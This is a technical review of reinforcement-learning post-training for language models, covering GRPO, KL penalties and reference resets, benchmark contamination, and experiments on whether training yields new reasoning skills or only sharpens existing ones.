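Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the format effect by grading answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct under two rules. The strict rule required a correct answer inside the right tags, while the lenient rule ignored the tags. Short GRPO training raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

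To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained one SAE on activity from the base model and all later checkpoints, so each feature meant the same thing throughout. The features that grew most were active on line breaks, arithmetic signs and the markers around formulas. When they added those features to the base model's activity, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's.

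A separate test used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. For each problem, the test sampled 64 answers from the base model.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems, with an average success rate of nearly one in four, so training had only to make it more consistent. But GSM8K's grade-school problems leave little room for training to teach anything new. With a sample of only 29, the true share of such problems that the base model can't solve could also be as high as about 10%.

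The same study found limits to the sharpening account. Another 2,000 steps of training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that better formatting cannot explain. Worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH500, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

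*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked for changes in how a small model represents errors in its own arithmetic. Those representations stayed about the same across 13 checkpoints, and the only detectable change was at the token that gives the final answer. Pass@256 did not fall in this run, so sharpening does not always reduce coverage. These results come from one model and one task.

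### Qwen models, memorised problems and starting points

Many of these experiments use Qwen2.5 models and well-known mathematics tests, and the models had probably seen some of those tests during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the problems.

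Memorised solutions raise a base model's pass@k without showing that it can reason, and they leave fewer problems that training could newly make solvable. They also help explain why rewards unrelated to correctness can work. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 but did not help Llama. Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On those, only correct rewards gave steady gains, and they took the trained model past the base model's estimated ceiling. For MATH500, the team had used pass@16 as that ceiling, which allows far fewer attempts than the hundreds or thousands in the coverage studies.

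Contamination most weakens the one-example result and the MATH500 figures from *Reasoning with Sampling*. It weakens Yue's crossing curves less, because the base model's 9-point lead was on Minerva, where Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the missing text of fewer than 1% of the truncated problems, and because the curves for Llama 3.1 8B also crossed.

The starting point may matter as much as the model family. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during a model's pretraining. When the model was first trained to imitate correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@k at larger k. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that the imitation training had already exposed the model to the solutions, leaving little to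 discover. Yue's mathematics models also started from pretrained versions and still lost coverage, but often only beyond 32 attempts, so the two results are compatible. A stricter test would use tasks that the base model never solves in thousands of attempts, because sharpening alone could not explain success on them.

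## Long training runs that keep replacing the reference model

With a fixed reference model, the KL penalty penalizes the policy for how far it has moved from its starting point. As a compromise between this and removing the penalty, some developers of long training runs periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. Each replacement resets the distance to zero, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets but not how far it moves in total.

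### Ten rounds in the ideal case

Call the training between two resets a round. Suppose every round has the same reward and the same β, and training reaches the exact optimum each time. The first round then ends at the tilted distribution of the base model π₀. The second round takes that distribution as its reference model and tilts it again:

$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}$$

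Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent, so after n rounds

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

A single run with the original reference model and a coefficient of β/n has the same optimum. In the ideal case, then, resetting the reference model gradually weakens the penalty.

With a right-or-wrong reward, each round multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). For a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, β = 1 gives:

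| Round | Success rate | Distance from the previous reference (nats) | Distance from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.05 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

A single round at β = 1 barely changes the policy, but ten of them make it almost always correct. No round ends more than about 0.12 nats from its own reference model, even though the last policy is 4.56 nats from the base model. (KL divergences do not add up like distances along a road, so the small steps come to much less than the total.)

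This procedure is the policy mirror descent that Shu and colleagues derived, with β as its step size. The final policy depends only on n/β, so β alone no longer determines where training ends. As in the tilted distribution, equally rewarded answers keep their base-model odds relative to each other through every round, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

If the reward changes between rounds, the exponents still add, and the result is π₀ multiplied by exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/β). Early rewards therefore have a permanent effect. Suppose a faulty checker gives one point to a certain kind of wrong answer for five rounds at β = 1, and the developers then fix it. By then, the odds of such an answer relative to other wrong answers have grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The corrected reward treats all wrong answers alike, so further rounds don't change that factor. A fixed reference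 model avoids this problem because the optimum doesn't depend on earlier rewards.

### Rounds that stop early

In practice, each round ends before the policy reaches the optimum. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured this shortfall on two small tasks. Qwen3.5-9B had to choose which of several safety tests to run next in one task, and the next step in checking a physics solution in the other. They trained the model for eight rounds at β = 0.375 and reset the reference model between rounds. If every round had reached its optimum, the eight rounds would have matched a single run at β = 0.375/8, or about 0.047.

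Each choice had only a few possible outcomes, so Song and Zhu could estimate the policy's distribution by sampling and calculate which β would have produced it. The effective β was 3.04 times the ideal value on one task and 3.45 times on the other, so eight real rounds moved the policy about as far as two or three exact ones. The tilt formula still described the direction of change fairly well. Its predictions for individual choices, made from the initial distribution and the fitted β, correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 and 0.89. Long mathematical solutions are a much harder case, because a program can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

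Finite sampling also limits a claimed advantage of repeated rounds. Shu and colleagues proved that, for the same total number of samples, drawing from successively improved policies finds a rare correct answer more often than drawing everything from the base model. For example, with β = 1 and ten rounds of 16 samples, an answer with probability 0.0001 under the base model would almost certainly appear in samples from the exact successive policies, but would have only a 1.6% chance of appearing in 160 samples from the base model. However, the exact policies incorporate the answer's reward before anyone has sampled it. In practice, the first 16 samples have only a 0.16% chance of containing the answer.

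The comparison also involves a method that collects all its samples in advance. GRPO draws new samples from the current policy throughout training, whether or not the reference model changes, so it does not need resets to get fresh samples. When Shu and colleagues repeated their offline method with the improved policy as the new reference, the best scores on grade-school mathematics and programming rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points. These were single runs, and the repeated version had a different sampling budget from the original.

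A reset can make a loss of variety permanent. In the earlier example of two correct solutions, the ratio of algebraic solutions to the other kind was 3 to 1 in the base model, and plain gradient ascent had raised it to 8 to 1 by the time the success rate reached 90%. A penalty towards the base model would favour a return to 3 to 1, even if only weakly. If the developers reset the reference model at that point, the next round's optimum keeps the ratio at 8 to 1, and the penalty discourages a return to 3 to 1.

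### DeepSeek's reset every 400 steps

DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 updates, so the run of 10,400 updates had 26 rounds, each with 25 batches of 8,192 sampled answers. DeepSeek used the same schedule in the first stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1.

*DeepSeek-R1* explains in its supplement that the policy can move far from the initial reference model over thousands of steps, and that the team updated the reference to balance how widely the policy could explore against training stability.

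The n-round formula cannot explain any benefit here. At β = 0.001, one exact round would multiply the odds of success by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Its optimum would already be correct practically every time on any problem that training could realistically solve, so another 25 rounds would make no noticeable difference. The resets could help only because the policy picks up small changes in wording and style on its way to the optimum. Over a long answer, as in the earlier example, the penalty for these changes can reach half the reward for a correct answer at this β, and a reset removes it. This explanation is reasonable, but the team did not report a matching run with a fixed reference model, which would show how much the resets mattered.

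### NVIDIA's eight runs

In July 2025, a team at NVIDIA described a much longer training effort on a small model in *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on solutions generated by R1. They used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with rewards that a program could compute. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on the team's 32 GPUs.

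The team used GRPO with β = 0.0001, a tenth of R1-Zero's value. From DAPO they took a higher upper clipping limit (here 1.4) and the removal of questions whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they did what they called a hard reset, in which they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size and direction of each update.

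| Run | Change at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, without instruction following; answers limited to about 8,000 tokens | Answers shortened, then lengthened as scores rose; training became unstable and scores fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again, with little change in length |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and did not stop |
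| 4 and 5 | Penalty for answers that did not end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter; scores levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 samples per question instead of 16; two hard resets | Scores and answer lengths rose again |
| 8 | Limit raised to about 16,000 tokens; back to 16 samples | Small gains on AIME, larger ones in other subjects |

Over the whole sequence, the average score rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model put its answers in a box, as in mathematics problems, instead of in the tags the puzzle prompts specified, so it failed even simple arithmetic puzzles. The trained model still made little progress on some of the harder puzzle types.

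The gains may also be slightly inflated, because the validation set contained parts of the final tests, including AIME 2024 and the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and the team used validation scores to decide when to reset and what to change. But this overlap can hardly explain such large improvements across so many tasks, and the results show that a small distilled model can keep improving through a very long reinforcement learning run.

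The role of the resets is much less certain. The best evidence is the step from run 1 to run 2, because the settings stayed the same. When the team continued run 1 without a reset, scores on the programming site Codeforces dropped sharply, but after a hard reset training recovered. A hard reset replaces the reference model and also clears the optimizer's running averages, and either change could have caused the recovery. After a burst of unusual gradients, those averages can distort later updates, so clearing them might have been enough. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to reset only the reference model in one run and only the optimizer in another, preferably several times each. The later resets are even harder to assess because the data, reward, number of samples and answer length changed after run 2.

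The NVIDIA team argued for replacing the reference model because the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy's useful updates shrink. This is surprising at β = 0.0001, because before GRPO rescales the rewards, the KL divergence must reach 10,000 nats for the penalty to equal the reward for a correct answer. In an 8,000-token answer, that is more than one nat per token.

A small penalty could still matter near a plateau, where the updates from different answers largely cancel while the penalty keeps pulling in one direction. GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence can also jump. If the policy samples a token that is 1,000 times as probable under the reference model as under the policy, that token alone contributes 1,000 − ln 1,000 − 1, or about 992. The team saw spikes in KL divergence when progress stalled. These could equally have been a symptom of unstable training or its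 cause, and a run with β = 0 from the same checkpoint would have helped to tell which.

### The penalty and entropy

The NVIDIA team kept the KL penalty mainly to prevent entropy collapse. They compared plain GRPO, with no penalty (β = 0), to three remedies: a KL penalty with β = 0.0001, DAPO's asymmetric clipping, and an entropy bonus that switched on when entropy fell below a target. With plain GRPO, entropy fell steeply early in training and stayed low. All three remedies reduced the fall to some degree. The team combined the penalty with asymmetric clipping because the entropy bonus required careful tuning of its target. Sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the collapse.

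Part of this effect follows from the penalty's formula, because the negative KL divergence includes the policy's entropy. The effect was also visible at β = 0.0001, which is more informative because a penalty that small barely changes the ideal success rate. Small penalties can therefore influence training even when they have practically no effect on its optimum.

Preserving entropy is useful only if the policy learns more as a result, and the comparison of remedies measured entropy, not test scores. In another experiment in *Scaling Up RL*, tightening the lower clipping limit from 0.8 to 0.9 raised entropy but did not improve learning. Raising the upper limit to 1.4 also increased entropy, and it gave the best validation scores. How a method keeps the policy random seems to matter as well as the amount of randomness.

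The same team explained why they kept the penalty when other recipes had dropped it. They argued that a policy needs to move far from its starting point mostly when the model has only been pretrained. Such a model has to develop long reasoning during the run, and a penalty can keep it too close to its original behavior. Their distilled model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so they saw value in keeping the policy close to it.

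This distinction is plausible, but the team tested only the distilled model, and other evidence does not fully support it. R1-Zero was trained from a pretrained model with a small KL penalty, although its reference model changed every 400 steps. Hu and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama model learned better without a KL term. How good the reference model is at the task probably matters more than whether it has been fine-tuned.

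### Separating resets from a weaker penalty

If resets worked only by weakening the penalty, a smaller β should do just as well. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by training policies to summarise Reddit posts. They trained against a learned reward model and judged the results with a larger "gold" reward model, much as Gao and colleagues had done. In the runs with resets, they replaced the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than the human-written one.

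| Starting model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The team tuned β separately for each method. For the smaller Pythia model, they showed that no weaker fixed penalty matched the resets. They then kept the original reference model but lowered the coefficient to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on. By the n-round formula, this schedule has the same optimum as resetting in every round. It did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

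The formula predicted the learned reward reasonably well. By the formula, a run with resets at β = 0.3 should match a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06 after five rounds, and after 1,200 steps the two runs scored similarly on the reward model used in training. But the gold score was clearly higher with resets, so the two policies must have earned their similar rewards in different ways, and the difference came from the path that training took.

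Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens late in a round. Once the reward stops rising, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles into a flatter region, where small changes to its weights have little effect on the reward. In the run they examined, the learned reward model was also more accurate there. The next round starts from that region and the penalty keeps the policy near it, whereas the declining schedule still pulls the policy towards the base model. Longer rounds gave better results, which is consistent with this explanation, but they required more training.

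These experiments isolate the effect of resets much better than NVIDIA's runs do, but the benefit depends on errors in a learned reward, and a rule that checks a final answer has fewer such errors. The benefit was also inconsistent on AlpacaFarm, a set of general user requests, where resets beat an ordinary penalty by half a point with the smallest of three models but lost by half a point and by 3.6 points with the other two.

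### Resetting when the policy has moved far enough

Replacing the reference model can also be part of the algorithm. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) replaces it either after a set number of updates or when the average KL divergence per token passes a target. The researchers aim to limit how far the policy moves in each stretch of training while still letting it "depart meaningfully" from its first checkpoint, as they put it in their conference slides.

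Their method uses the recent policy that generated the training answers as the reference. The program can save the token probabilities when it generates the answers, so it does not need a second model in GPU memory during the updates, which removes one of the practical reasons for dropping the penalty. They also correct an error in GRPO's penalty, which omits a factor needed when the answers come from a slightly older policy. The correction multiplies each token's KL term by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one.

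They trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics for 400 steps. One version of their method scored 50.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 44.7% for DAPO and 33.5% for GRPO. The loss function and form of clipping also differed, so the scores do not show how much the moving reference contributed.

The KL penalty was originally meant to keep the policy close to the original model. Ziegler and colleagues also measured the distance during training and compared it with a target, but when the policy had moved too far, their controller raised β to bring it back. The newer method instead replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing for as long as training lasts.

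## Evidence that training can produce behaviour the base model lacked

A policy can differ greatly from its base model, for instance in writing style, without having gained any ability. Researchers have used three standards for what counts as new, and whether training has produced something new depends on which one is applied.

### What counts as new behaviour

Under the simplest standard, a correct answer is new if the base model never produces one in some large number of attempts. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a new skill as a reasoning strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining abilities the model already has. Under a third standard, transfer, a procedure is new only if it also works on kinds of problem that training did not cover.

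Suppose a base model can perform two steps reliably but joins them in only one attempt in 100,000, and training makes it join them almost every time. In 1,000 samples, the base model would have a 1% chance of producing the joined solution, so the sampling standard would probably count it as new. In a million samples, the base model would almost certainly produce it, so it would no longer count as new. A researcher looking for new combinations would credit the training in both cases, because the base model hardly ever joined the steps. Under the transfer standard, the result depends on whether the trained policy can also join other pairs of steps that it never practised together, which a policy that had only memorised one joined solution could not do.

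### From no successes in 128 samples to a full score

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the clearest cases under the sampling standard. The team based a set of programming problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. A factory can remove a colour from the front of the string, add one to the end, and route the robot according to what it finds. The team invented a text syntax for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen either in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, HAS, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

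The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned. It solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts each. GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise also got nowhere, because every group contained only failures. The team therefore trained in stages:

| Stage | Reward | Length | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Share of tests passed | About 100 steps | Under 1% |
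| Flat phase | 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | About 450 steps | Under 1% |
| Breakthrough | Same as in the flat phase | Short | Sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The warm-up reward let GRPO compare incorrect programs, since a program that passes six tests out of ten gets a higher reward than one that passes three. This reward soon stopped helping because a program can pass many tests without using the right algorithm, but by then the policy occasionally wrote a fully correct program. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a correct program about every 13 steps, which the all-or-nothing reward could then reinforce.

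Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term from earlier work on networks that generalise abruptly after long training. Steady exponential growth also looks flat at first, so the curve alone does not prove a sudden discovery. A success rate that started at 0.01% and doubled every 50 steps would stay below 1% for about 330 steps, then reach 50% about 280 steps later.

A 14-billion-parameter model from another model family showed the same pattern on HAS. The warm-up failed on a harder puzzle family called PREPEND, where the share of tests passed rose a little but no program passed them all. Training on easier puzzles first could replace the warm-up, but only if those puzzles resembled the target. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for HAS, while puzzles of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not.

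The team measured transfer with a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained the model on six basic kinds of scene, some of which it could already solve occasionally.

| Test scenes | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Untrained combinations, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
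| Special cases that call for a different approach, such as perfectly periodic motion | Near zero |

The policy could combine what it had practised and handle somewhat harder scenes, but it did not find a different approach when it needed one. The HAS result is also less exotic than it looks, because a factory that detects a pattern works much like a finite-state machine, a standard topic in computer science. The model may have already known the idea and learned to express it in the game's unfamiliar language. The behaviour still counts as new under the sampling standard.

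These runs had no KL penalty (β = 0). The team did not report a matching run with one, so the results do not show that removing it was necessary.

### Skills built from known parts

Yuan and colleagues tested composition with 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or doubling every character. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct worked answers for single functions, leaving the definitions out of the prompts so that the model had to memorise what each function did. They then trained it on nested functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

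| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% | About 15% |

Practice on pairs therefore helped with longer chains, but practice on single functions did not. The second stage had no KL penalty. On chains of five functions, a policy trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. On chains of one or two, its lead shrank as attempts increased, as in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies mostly used problems that base models could already solve, which left little reason to learn a new skill.

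The kind of error also changed. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting altogether. Afterwards none did, and the most common error was misapplying a single function.

However, Llama had almost certainly seen a lot of nested code in pretraining. The first stage used about 116,000 examples with only one function each, which may have taught the model to stop after one. In that case, reinforcement learning partly restored an ability the model had gained in pretraining.

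The team also tested transfer to Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved three-number puzzles in 17% of attempts. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions alone, it solved them in 35%. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely. The improvement counts as new under the transfer standard but hardly under the sampling standard, because a model that succeeds in 17% of attempts can find many of the answers in a few samples. On four-number puzzles, success rose from almost zero to about 6%, which comes closer to counting as new under both standards.

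Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and classified solutions by how the calculations were nested. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on, and nesting patterns they had not seen. They mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones. They still struggled with expressions nested mostly on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

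Other experiments give conflicting results on what models need in order to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark from some of the researchers behind *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained models separately on each skill in a pair. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Models writing the bouncing-ball programs did combine separately trained skills, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the ease of merging pieces of code. Combining two mathematical ideas may require an additional idea.

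*Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model on problems that each chained together three to five small algebra questions. Reinforcement learning worked well if the model had first been fine-tuned on some two-part chains. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could answer the questions separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan's results. A likely explanation is that the starting models differed in how often they succeeded by chance, since Yuan's two-function problems were short enough for occasional successes.

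Later work supports including composed problems in the training data. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other, then tested on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. These are average scores, so they do not show whether the base models could have found the answers with more attempts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills might not be enough for composition.

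### Experiments with known pretraining

Researchers can rule out overlooked examples in the pretraining data by creating all of it themselves. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer only if every step was correct, to exclude lucky guesses.

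On problems of two to ten operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, so it only made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Problems of 11 to 14 operations were at the edge of the base model's ability, since it sometimes solved them in 128 attempts. Training on those raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not give comparable gains.

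This is direct evidence that training on easier problems can let a policy overcome the sampling limit. The team recommends choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

Pretraining still had to include some simple examples of a new setting. In another experiment, the team varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple problems with a second kind of story, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning carried the model's skills over to that setting, even on problems with 20 operations, when the share was 1%, but not when it was zero or 0.1%.

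Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also checked every step of every solution. Their small model learned rules for replacing strings of letters; one rule might replace ae with c, and another bc with a. Pretraining contained only single applications of such rules, in random sequences. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts, such as turning bae directly into a.

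| Single steps beyond the token limit | Problems solved by the pretrained model in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 6.25% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 0% |

After GRPO, the model solved problems at all these levels within 16 attempts. Shortcuts that merged successive steps began to spread after about 5,000 iterations, and by about 12,500 they were more common than single steps. The model reused these shortcuts on later problems.

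Imitating its own successful answers made the model improve faster at first, but it soon stopped improving and used many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with the arithmetic of a GRPO group. If n of G answers succeed, and a certain step appears in k⁺ successful answers and k⁻ failed ones, the push towards that step is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

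Suppose two of eight answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. The step's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so GRPO discourages the step. Imitation copies the step because it uses only the successful answers.

The shortcuts depended on runs of consecutive shortening steps in the pretraining data. A control model whose pretraining data contained shortening steps about as often, but less often in a row, did not learn to use shortcuts reliably. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning builds on partial procedures learned in pretraining, and it means the shortcuts were new only in a limited sense.

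The team used a KL penalty towards the frozen pretrained model, with β = 0.001. This small penalty did not prevent new behaviour, as expected from the tilted distribution at this β.

A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Fine-tuning first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, using invented symbols for the gates. There were 40 test circuits at each of four difficulty levels. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, while the fine-tuned starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The two shortcuts that training had required worked on all 42 test circuits where they applied. A related shortcut that training never required worked on seven of nine circuits, and one with a different structure worked on none of 11.

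In both tasks, the hard problems could not be solved one step at a time within the token limit. With a higher limit, the starting models might well have solved many of them that way. Training added a shorter method, which is a narrower achievement than reaching answers that step-by-step work could never have produced.

### Narrowing first and widening later

Longer training cost Yue's models some of their coverage, while Abdulsalam's model found most of its shortcuts late. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that both results belong to one process. They derive the average change in a token's logit z under GRPO, leaving out clipping and the KL penalty:

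$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))A(v) - \sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)A(u)\Big]$$

Here η is the learning rate and A is a token's advantage. The term in brackets is the token's advantage minus the average advantage, so this is the same rule that made the more common of two correct solutions take over under plain gradient ascent. In this case, though, the rare option is better than the familiar one.

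Suppose a policy can begin a solution in three ways. The "push" in the table is the token's probability times the difference between its success rate and the policy's average. It gives the direction and relative size of the update.

| Opening | Success rate | Probability, early | Push, early | Probability, later | Push, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 60% | 0.5 | +0.125 | 0.9998 | +0.00001 |
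| Poor method | 10% | 0.499 | −0.125 | 0.0001 | −0.00005 |
| Rare, better method | 100% | 0.001 | +0.00065 | 0.0001 | +0.00004 |

Early in training, the push toward the familiar method is about 190 times as large as the push toward the better one. During this narrowing phase, the policy comes to rely on the familiar method, and the better method can become even rarer. Once the policy uses the familiar method almost every time, that method is no longer better than average, so the push toward it nearly disappears. The better method still beats the average by 40 points, so it receives the largest upward push in the later figures. If training continues, the better method can eventually become the dominant one, and the policy can then solve problems that the familiar method could not.

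The formula describes an average, so a real run might end before sampling the better method. The widening phase also occurs only if the familiar method still fails sometimes, because otherwise training does not push the policy towards an alternative.

Yao and colleagues therefore suggest training for longer and updating only on answers that score below their group's average. This lowers the probability of failed answers without directly reinforcing the successful ones. In their tests, the method gave competitive accuracy and preserved much of the base model's variety.

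The account explains how longer training could reverse a loss of coverage, but not how long that would take. Yue's run showed no reversal in 450 steps. The phases may also occur at different times for different problems, which would be consistent with the earlier study of overtraining, where some problems became solvable while others were being lost.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to the pretrained Qwen3-4B and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised the share of correct first attempts from 10.00% to 19.32%. The team then tried to reproduce this gain by changing how the base model generated its answers, without changing its weights.

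In the main test, the program gave both models the same partial answer at every step. If their most likely next tokens differed, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled the next token from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model.

| What generated the answers | Correct first attempts | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
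| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Base model, using the trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | None |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The trained model usually began with "Alright", and starting the base model's answers with that word gave more than a third of the gain. That part looks like sharpening, because one word cannot contain a new method. Borrowing the trained model's tokens at later positions added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's most likely token at the same positions gave only 1.5, so most of the benefit came from which tokens the trained model chose, not from less random sampling.

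The team examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Of the 9,099 tokens borrowed from the trained model that changed the text, about 75% were everyday words and phrasing, 12% concerned the formatting of formulas, and fewer than 3% were words of reflection or their beginnings, such as "Wait" and "Re". Some of these rare words had a large effect. One problem asked for the number of integer solutions to an equation that splits into two cases. The answer initially gave 51 solutions for one case and 67 for the other, a total of 118. The base model's top choice was then to start a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The text that followed, mostly the base model's own, included a check for overlap, which showed that one solution belonged to both cases, and gave the correct answer, 117.

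So the base model could carry out the check but had not started it unprompted. None of its own 16 attempts gave the answer 117. Inserting "Wait" by rule greatly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the trained model had learned when a check was useful. The base model's uncertainty predicted well where the two models would differ most, but not which token to use there.

Four percent is still about 250 tokens per answer, and the trained model chose each one based on all the preceding text. The experiment shows where the models differ, but it doesn't measure how much the trained model had to learn to make those choices.

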